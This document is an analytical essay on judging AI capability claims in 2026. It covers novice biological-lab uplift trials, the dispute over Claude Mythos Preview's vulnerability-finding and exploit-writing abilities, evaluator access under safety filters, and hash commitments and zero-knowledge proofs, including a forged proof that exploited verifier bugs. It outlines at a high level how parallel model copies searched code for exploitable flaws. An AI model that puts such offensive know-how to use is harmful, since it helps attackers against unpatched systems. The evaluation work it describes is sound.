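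In one step of the laboratory trial, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them. Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as asking for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 then produced the right result. The obvious explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to join the pieces.

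That account changed in November 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and chat records on behalf of RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those, 12 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Much of the failure had come earlier, from bad advice. The 2025 models made several serious mistakes that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make.

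If all 60 had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished this step instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the right answer out of a weak model may also have been better at laboratory work. Nobody has published the same trial with 2026 models. But the 1.4-fold estimate applies to models that labs have since replaced, and the reanalysis gives good reason to expect a higher estimate from a trial of newer ones. Anthropic's assessments have also shifted towards greater capability, from uncertainty about Mythos Preview to a judgment that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help someone with basic training.

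Trials in 2026 had mixed results. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues had people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without a model. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans.

The developer of a model called Beam published a more sweeping result in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and the developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But the trial had no comparison group using only ordinary tools, so it could not measure uplift over them. The scores are fair evidence that the task was too hard for most of these people in five hours, and very little evidence about what either model adds.

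### Why claims shrink

The faults behind these claims are fairly ordinary. Beam's developer had no baseline measurement of what people achieve without the model, so its reassuring claim was too strong. A missing baseline can just as easily make an alarming claim too strong.

Reporting successes without the number of attempts hides the failures. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved its Erdős problem, a new database of AI attempts showed a success rate of only one or two percent, and Tao warned that people rarely publish the failures while the successes go viral. The ransomware paper did give a denominator, 2,811 attacks, but its numerator counted attacks by groups that might use AI instead of attacks that used it.

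Claims also shrink when readers learn that people gave the model hints. OpenAI's story about GPT-4 became much less convincing once readers learned how much humans had prompted it and intervened. The same problem weakened critics' claim that small models had matched Claude Mythos Preview, because those models had been given the faulty code directly. Price's experiment is persuasive partly because it rules out such hints.

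Weil overstated how new the solutions were, since other mathematicians had already found them without Bloom knowing. A lab could likewise announce as new a software flaw that the developers already know about or a weapon method that is already in a textbook, and only someone who knows the field well is likely to notice the mistake.

The hardest fault to avoid is a test that doesn't resemble the real world. Written answers don't test laboratory work, and a five-hour session is far shorter than the months a determined group could spend. These differences can make an estimate too high or too low. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people with more practice might have got more out of the same models. A study whose participants use AI badly will underestimate how much it helps attackers who are better at using it.

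### What famous cases can't tell

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often labs exaggerate. They are famous because something went wrong or because people argued about them, and people seldom write articles about an announcement turning out to be accurate. Also, the ransomware figure didn't come from an AI lab, and the Erdős posts weren't about a danger.

The bias can also run the other way. A lab that wrongly reassures the public may never learn of its mistake, because few people have the means to repeat a biology trial. To get a real rate, someone would have to list every milestone claim as labs make them, including claims that a model is safe, and check each one after a fixed time. A list made after the outcomes are known would overrepresent the memorable failures.

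### How many alarms are true

Without such a list, a hypothetical example can still show which numbers matter. Suppose labs investigate 1,000 suspected milestones, of which 10% are real, and announce 90% of the real ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 900 that they also announce.

| | False-alarm rate of 20% | False-alarm rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real milestones announced | 90 | 90 |
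| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Share of announcements that are true | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Real milestones missed | 10 | 10 |

With the higher rate, most announcements are wrong even though labs dismiss four out of five of the unreal milestones. There are nine times as many unreal milestones as real ones, so a modest error rate among them swamps the true alarms. In general, if p is the share of suspected milestones that are real, h the share of those that labs announce, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of announcements that are true is

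ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

The table makes the stricter labs look better than they should, because it assumes that they miss no more real dangers than the others. A lab that demands stronger evidence before speaking, without improving its tests, will usually miss more. If the rate of false alarms fell to 5% but labs announced only 60% of the real milestones, they would avoid 135 false alarms and miss 30 more real dangers. That is an improvement only if missing a real danger is less than 4.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm, which might be true for a flaw in a minor program but almost certainly isn't for a weapon that could kill thousands. For such a weapon, the better way to cut false alarms is to improve the test, for example by adding a control group or counting the failed attempts.

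The result also depends heavily on p, the share of suspected milestones that are real, which rises as models improve. If p were 30% instead of 10%, labs with a 20% false-alarm rate would be right about two times in three, even if they were no more careful. Nobody has measured these rates for AI labs. But a reader who dismisses a warning in late 2026 because of GPT-2 or the Erdős posts is judging it by claims about weaker models.

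## Claude Mythos Preview: the claim, the rebuttals and the later measurements

Outsiders began testing Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview within two days of the announcement on April 7, 2026, and new figures were still coming out in November. Some of the claims have held up much better than others.

### The claims of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues used a fairly simple method. Mythos Preview first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then searched the most promising files in parallel, each on an isolated machine where it could run the program to test suspected flaws. Their instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability. A final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones.

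Critics later focused mostly on two of the flaws this search found. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit within hours, with no human help after the initial request. The attack code was too long for the space the flaw provided, so the model split it across six messages.

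The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. It is much harder to spot. OpenBSD compares the numbers on network packets by subtracting one from the other, and the subtraction overflows when they are about two billion apart. An attacker can therefore pick a number that passes two checks when no number should pass both.

Anthropic was most emphatic about exploits. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never written one unaided. Mythos Preview picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) explained that known flaws matter because many machines go unpatched for a while. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview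 took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

For some unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only digital fingerprints of its files, which it could later use to prove it had held them. It gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. Anthropic also planned to sell access through Glasswing. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

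### Two bugs behind 181 exploits

Carlini and colleagues had compared 181 working Firefox exploits by Mythos Preview with two by Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, shows that the 181 were successful attempts out of 250. Testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes to start from and five attempts at each. Nearly every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from.

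Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs, and the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%, or from 181 successful attempts to about 11, a result critics seized on. Most of the 181 exploits were therefore repeats. Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

That is still an improvement, because an attacker needs only one way in, and a model that almost always picks the weakest point is more dangerous than one that only sometimes finds it. But a reader of the blog post could easily have taken 181 as a measure of breadth. The post also described all its exploits as working on systems with every defense switched on, which, according to its own footnote, wasn't true of the Firefox test.

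Similarly, in the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Anthropic published this in the system card, although few companies volunteer evidence that their models are less capable than claimed.

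### The small-model rebuttal

The rebuttal that critics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, described an experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight cheap models, most of them free to download, the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that held the FreeBSD flaw, along with notes on where the function's data came from. All eight recognized the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, although the prompt included an instruction to consider what happens when the packet numbers wrap around.

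A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort ran the same check on more models and added the results to the post on April 9, crediting Brower. The models wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms like these make a cheap model much less useful in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all five but also flags 10% of the sound functions produces about 1,000 false alarms, or 200 for every real flaw. The rate in Fort's check was far higher than 10%, though ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than code that differs from a flawed version by a single repair.

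Fort acknowledged in the post that the results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and that nobody at AISLE had tried to build the exploits. His main argument was that a good automated system would cut the code into small pieces anyway, so the system around a model matters more than the model.

Many people who cited the experiment left out these limits. One forum post was titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. *The jagged frontier of AI security* went further and reported that cheaper models produced fewer false positives than most of the expensive ones. That result came from a test on one short piece of code, and most of the cheap models then failed on the repaired FreeBSD function.

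The blog flyingpenguin first said that the FreeBSD flaw "was found before Mythos". A later version, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, accepts Nicholas Carlini's confirmation that Mythos Preview found the flaw between February 24 and March 26. It keeps the same conclusion but now bases it on AISLE's eight-out-of-eight result.

AISLE's claim grew too. In April, Fort had written only that the discovery side was "broadly accessible". By June, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claimed that AISLE "undoubtedly" matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws. The evidence was a count of the flaws publicly credited to each: three each in FreeBSD, and five to AISLE and one to Mythos in an April release of the encryption software OpenSSL. These counts are good evidence that Mythos Preview left real flaws for others to find. But they don't show how much time,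 money or human skill went into each search, and they leave out flaws not yet made public, so they are weak evidence that the two are equal.

### Searching whole files

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a test closer to Anthropic's search in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw and eight tries to find it. Semgrep concluded that none of them found either flaw "without extremely revealing hints".

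Its detailed results are less bleak than that. GPT-5.4 identified the right function in the FreeBSD file, and part of the flaw's mechanism, in two of eight tries. When Semgrep gave the models only the relevant function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the type of flaw in the FreeBSD code, and Opus 4.6 fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw in one of eight tries. Choosing the function gives the model a big hint, but not an extremely revealing one.

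Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of its runs will miss it in all eight about 92% of the time (0.99^8). Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

Vidoc Security, another vendor, got much better results from public models by changing the procedure. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes having a model divide each file into chunks and then assigning a separate copy to each chunk. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in three out of three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model fully identified two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

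The two companies' results conflict less than their headlines do. Opus 4.6 did badly when it had to read a long file at once but well when it read the file in pieces. Vidoc Security still told the models which file to search, but it put the cost at under $30 per file. At that price, searching a thousand files would cost at most $30,000, not far above the nearly $20,000 Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, though people would then have to check the false alarms. A well-organized team could probably have found both flaws with Anthropic's previous model, which was already on sale. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the exploits.

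All three companies that ran these tests sell security products, and Anthropic sells the model, so everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. It is more useful to ask the same questions of a rebuttal as of an announcement: what the testers gave the model, how many times it tried, and how often it raised a false alarm. By that standard, "small models found the same bugs" was an overclaim, and Semgrep's reply also overclaimed, though less.

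### One flaw in curl

The curl test was simpler because the person responsible for the code judged the results. Curl is a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else with access scanned curl and sent him the report on May 6. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

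Stenberg, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), called the excitement "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and to perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. Stenberg conceded that the earlier tools had the easiest bugs to find, and that results from one program are weak evidence about others.

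Mythos Preview missed a good deal in curl that other people and tools could find, unless most of the flaws reported since its scan entered the code afterward. Within weeks of the scan, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed curl vulnerabilities. Epoch AI suggested in June that earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have, but this would not mean that curl had almost nothing left to find.

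The scan is therefore stronger evidence against Anthropic's claim about discovery than it first appeared. But it was a single scan, and a thousand runs might have found more. Stenberg also did not describe the methods or budget of the person who ran it.

Firefox is the main counterexample. Of the 423 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April, it credited 271 to Mythos Preview. A browser is much larger than curl and gives attackers many more ways in, so it probably had more flaws left to find. Mozilla's staff could also use the model directly.

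### Two versions with one name

Another rebuttal was that Anthropic had little reason to restrict Mythos Preview if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally capable. GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had put it on general sale without causing a wave of attacks.

Epoch AI traced part of this to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let some outsiders test an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing's participants received a much stronger version on April 7. Because both had the same name, people mistakenly applied accurate scores for the early version to the model in the announcement.

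Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show how the confusion spread. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, called the model a step up from earlier ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks without human help. In May, AISI tested a newer version on two simulated networks. This version took over the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. It also did better than GPT-5.5.

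ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* presented the higher May estimate of the model's ability as progress within a month of the launch. But according to Epoch, Glasswing participants had been using the stronger version since April 7. The estimate rose because AISI had tested a different version, and anyone who read only the April results would have underestimated what defenders already had. Anthropic could have prevented much of this confusion by giving the two versions different names.

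Some tests were also too easy to separate the models, because both scored near the maximum. New tests released in May were hard enough to separate them.

### Seven months ahead at exploits

The harder tests measured exploit writing. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model also gets the patch for each flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the same tools, and the best result with a custom setup was two.

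For one flaw, Mythos Preview used an attack plan that Seunghyun Lee, an ExploitBench co-author, had discussed with another expert. Both had dismissed the plan as too complex. Lee wrote that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

ExploitGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley and several partners, contains 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off the usual defenses, so the result doesn't measure how many attacks would work on a protected system.

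Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests itself, which is normally a reason for caution. But on ExploitBench, a program graded the exploits automatically and the benchmark's authors checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, so those results are considerably better evidence than a company's own count on its own test.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025, and placed the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had continued at its usual pace, the best models would have reached this level around November 2026, and plausibly at any time from July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap slightly, so it is less certain how far Mythos Preview leads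 GPT-5.5 than that it does.

### An unclear gain in discovery

Epoch found no comparably hard test for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organizations had disclosed. In April the number was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above it.

Bigger budgets may explain part of that apparently dramatic effect, because Glasswing had also given out up to $100 million in free use. Suppose a company finds 10 flaws a month with an old model, then gets a new model and five times the budget, and finds 30. If the old model would have found 25 with the larger budget, the new one accounts for only five of the extra 20. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models on the same budget for the companies in Epoch's count. Mozilla's increase, though impressive, has the same problem.

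Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Both are valuable because people still have to check the reports. XBOW, a security company with access to the model, was more enthusiastic. It judged the model substantially better than earlier ones at finding candidate flaws when the model could read the source code.

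However, Semgrep's later test, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one kind of flaw, which lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifying number. Semgrep acknowledged that it had scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once. The ranking is weak evidence about the model in general, but if Mythos had a clear lead in finding every kind of flaw, that lead should have appeared even in an imperfect test.

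A fair trial would give two models the same code and budget, then count how many flaws maintainers confirm and how many hours they spend on false alarms. Publishing the results would not help attackers if the testers waited until the flaws were fixed.

### How each claim has fared

| What Anthropic claimed in April | Judgment as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws | Probably true; reviewers have confirmed thousands of flaws, though not that all are serious |
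| It was far better than earlier models at writing exploits | True, on strong evidence |
| It was also a leap ahead at finding flaws | Unproven; some improvement is likely, but public models were already good |
| It could outdo all but the most skilled humans | Plausible, but without a direct contest to support it |
| Other developers would soon have similar models | True |
| General release would be too dangerous | A reasonable judgment that capability tests alone can't settle |

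The first claim was the hardest to check in April. By November 2, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The other 31,590 may contain a larger share of false alarms, since reviewers got the most severe reports first. The total also includes seven months of searching after the announcement, so it can't show exactly how many flaws Anthropic had found by that day.

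Software maintainers had patched only 629, or about 12%, of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without the outside review, and warns that these may contain false positives. In April it had warned that it might have to relax its rule of checking every report before sending it. Partners such as Mozilla also repair flaws they find themselves, so the 12% doesn't measure everything Glasswing achieved.

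Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. This is the informed opinion of a partner that had free access. A contest in which people and the model search the same unfamiliar code would be better evidence.

Anthropic's forecast about its rivals came true within five months, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. For discovery alone, Vidoc's results suggest that models with similar ability were already on sale when Anthropic made the forecast.

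Whether general release would have been too dangerous depends on what attackers would have done with the model and how quickly defenders could have responded. Epoch thought wide availability would force companies to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. GPT-5.5's quiet launch is only weak evidence against this, because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at writing exploits. The US government took the danger seriously enough to shut off access to the next model, Mythos 5, for a time in June, but officials can overestimate a model too. Attack records from before and after models of this strength became widely available would be better evidence than either.

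## Checking a claim while its details stay secret

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, readers had to judge a claim about thousands of flaws after seeing the details of only a few. A lab can let outsiders test such a claim by giving them private access to the model. It can publish a fingerprint of a secret document and release the document later. For some claims, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. AI labs and Google's quantum computing team used these methods in 2026, and each had weaknesses that readers could easily miss.

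### Testers with private access

Outside testers can investigate almost any claim, including one that can't be checked mathematically, such as whether a model helps a novice work with a virus. The public sees the result, while only the lab and the testers see the dangerous details. Anthropic lists several organizations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the evaluation group METR.

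The value of such a test depends on the terms of access. Suppose a lab lends testers its model Heron for three days with the safeguards on, and Heron refuses to attack the pump software. The testers learn that the safeguards held for three days, but not whether Heron could carry out the attack. If the lab can read their questions, it can train the next version on them. If the lab has to approve the report and none appears, readers can't tell whether the testers found nothing or the lab objected.

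Some of these problems came up with Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic put on general sale with safeguards. Automatic filters screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, and could choose to send the prompt on to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic's coding app did record each switch in a log separate from the answer, so testers who searched the logs could separate the two models' work.

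The scores still depended heavily on how testers counted the flagged questions. Vals AI, a testing company, tested the model on graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, the model scored 93% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the model scored 56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

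Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly everything on biology and cybersecurity. Testers who have only the public product can therefore learn almost nothing about the abilities that most dangerous-capability announcements concern. They need a version without the filters to measure those abilities, but its score overstates what customers could get out of the model, since customers can't use that version. A thorough evaluator would test both versions and date the results, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

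Testers also have secrets to protect. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with private questions, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. A government agency with classified questions about weapons would have even more reason to refuse.

The testers who complained mostly rank commercial models, so their trouble is not evidence that AISI or METR received the wrong model. But private access doesn't remove the problem. Readers had already applied AISI's early results for Mythos Preview to a stronger version with the same name.

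### A fingerprint now, the document later

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its hash. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same hash. Someone who publishes a file's hash therefore commits to that exact file without showing it.

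Suppose Heron's lab finishes its report on the pump flaw on March 1 and posts its hash that day. On July 1, after the pump makers have repaired their software, the lab publishes the report. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one posted in March. If the two match, the lab had this exact report on March 1, because a later change from "1 success in 200 attempts" to "1 success in 20" would have changed the hash.

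The file that the lab hashes has to be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of the faulty product, an attacker could hash the name of every pump controller on the market and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

Carlini and colleagues included more than a dozen hashes of secret files in their April post. The files described, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document after disclosure. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents. The files could all have contained nonsense, and no reader could have known until the documents came out.

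In May, Anthropic extended the practice to a public ledger. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. On November 2, the ledger held 7,349 hashes for flaws that the company had reported or planned to report, about a fifth of the candidate flaws its models had found. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after it tells the software's maintainer about the flaw, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then download the details and check them against the hash.

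Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the first day when someone else could have copied the hash. A lab could easily fix this by sending each new batch of hashes to an archive it doesn't control.

Hashes also allow cheating by selection. A forecaster could publish the hashes of ten contradictory predictions, reveal the one that came true and never mention the rest. Anthropic's rules guard against this. The company never removes a hash from the ledger and marks any finding it withdraws, so readers can count how many commitments it has honored, abandoned or left sealed.

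Even a genuine hash with a reliable date can't prove that a finding was new. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed several ledger entries in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainer. The maintainer may have fixed the flaw independently, or another researcher may have found it first, as AISLE had with a flaw in OpenSSL. VulnCheck also criticized the lack of updates to the ledger in its first three weeks.

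The method works best for software flaws, which become safe to describe once they are fixed. A lab could never publish a file on how to make an untreatable virus, but it could show the file to a government agency, which could confirm the match.

A lab could also hash the model file. Two versions with the same name would have different hashes, so an evaluator could state which one it had tested. But an evaluator who can reach the model only over the internet would have to trust the lab to report the correct hash.

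### Proving a figure without the method

A zero-knowledge proof can support a claim on the day it is announced, while a hash gives no reason to believe the claim until the document appears. Google tried such a proof on March 31, 2026, when it announced that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than experts had thought. This form of encryption protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much internet traffic. No existing quantum computer can break it. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that doing so would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is about a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

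Google published the resource figures but withheld the circuits, the detailed sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) argues for publishing at least the figures, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off the slow move to safer encryption. But an unsupported warning could also do harm, because a currency depends on public confidence and a false alarm might itself work as an attack. Google therefore needed people to believe the figures without seeing the circuits.

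Trail of Bits, a security company, explains the technique with a small example in Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof convinces anyone that the program really ran and produced 5, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret input was a circuit, and the program tested it:

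1. The program generated 9,024 random problems from the contents of the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones.
2. It ran the circuit on each problem and checked the answer.
3. It counted the circuit's qubits and its Toffoli gates, the costly operations that largely determine how long an attack takes.
4. It published upper limits for these counts, along with a hash of the circuit.

If the circuit gave wrong answers to more than 1% of all possible problems, its chance of passing would be at most 0.99^9,024, which is less than 1 in 10^39. The chance has to be that small because a cheater could keep altering a faulty circuit to get new problems until one version passed by luck.

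Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that Google proved figures for only one step of the attack it announced, called point addition. Estimating the full attack from that step takes further reasoning, although the arithmetic is simple. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives the formula as 28 point additions, each with about 200,000 extra Toffoli gates for looking up stored values. At 2.7 million gates per addition before lookups, the total is about 81 million, which is within Google's published limit of 90 million. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits is much less certain, because it depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Google's estimate that a prepared machine could break a key in about nine minutes depends on such assumptions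 too.

Symbolic Software accepted the warning and told its clients to design new systems for a world with quantum computers. It worried more about the precedent. Outsiders could once look for mistakes or improvements in a published circuit, but now they could only confirm the statement Google had chosen to prove. A less careful company could prove something narrow and let readers assume the proof covered everything in the press release.

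### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. According to the proof, Trail of Bits had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The company had exploited bugs in Google's testing program and had made no advance in quantum computing.

One bug let an invalid code trigger Toffoli gates without counting them, which hid almost six million gates. Another let the circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, so it could erase qubits in a way that would ruin a real quantum calculation. The forged proof passed Google's own verification, and nobody could have distinguished it from a genuine one by examining it.

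Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on April 15, 16 days after first posting it, and added a public note saying they had fixed a bug affecting the proof. This is a good example of correcting the evidence for a true claim. Until then, readers had trusted the proof more than they should have.

Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program with thorough instructions. A lab that kept such a program secret would be asking the public to trust a proof that might be undermined by similar bugs. According to Trail of Bits, zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

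### Sixty-three days

On June 1, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published complete circuits with code. They needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Ivezic (2026), who runs a quantum consulting firm, notes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that they came out 63 days after Google's paper. Ivezic argues that planners could now use the figures with confidence because anyone could inspect circuits that achieved them.

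Google's own publications helped Schrottenloher. The part of point addition that uses the most resources is a kind of multiplication that relies on Euclid's algorithm, a procedure with many small steps. The key technique saves qubits by recording the choice the algorithm makes at each step and replaying the choices later. Google researchers had explained it months earlier in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team knew outsiders could read its earlier papers and "put two and two together".

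The 63 days are therefore poor evidence of how long a zero-knowledge proof can protect a secret, because the secret might have lasted much longer if the key idea had never been published. But most technical advances build on published work, so a lab that plans to withhold a method should first check whether its own papers already contain the key idea.

Gidney thinks the secret would have come out soon anyway. Announcing a solution while refusing to share it attracts people to the problem (the attention hazard), and sometimes they can solve it simply because they know a solution exists (the idea hazard). A zero-knowledge proof makes the idea hazard worse, because rivals no longer have to wonder whether the claim is a bluff. Gidney adds that criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details.

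There is some evidence that the announcement drew many people to the problem. Gidney wrote that a public contest to improve point addition was starting as a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes such a contest, in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved one another's circuits. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. By July 26 the best score was less than half of Google's. But the contest's task was easier than the real attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. When Long and colleagues adapted the circuit to the real task, its score was still about a third lower than Google's.

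Gidney concluded that the benefits of the proof had been negligible: "We should just publish openly." That seems right for these circuits. Nobody has a computer that can run them, and Google's target for moving to safer encryption is 2029, so 63 days of secrecy gave defenders almost nothing. The conclusion doesn't apply to an exploit for unpatched software, which attackers can use on the day it leaks. There, 63 days might give defenders enough time to release a patch.

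An AI lab could use the same method only for claims that a program can check. "We hold a file that takes control of this browser" might qualify, since a program can simulate the browser and check the result. According to Babbush and colleagues, researchers had suggested zero-knowledge proofs for software flaws before Google's paper, but had mostly demonstrated them on flaws that were already public. A proof like this about the browser would show that the lab has an exploit, but not that its model wrote it without human help, which is usually more newsworthy. Attackers would also learn from it which browser to study. No program can check whether written instructions would produce a working virus, so biological claims still need human testers.

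### Who decides what stays secret

These methods all leave the lab to decide what to withhold. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for that decision, as part of a code for research on keeping AI systems safe. It is built around a four-step disclosure ladder:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, testing procedure, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
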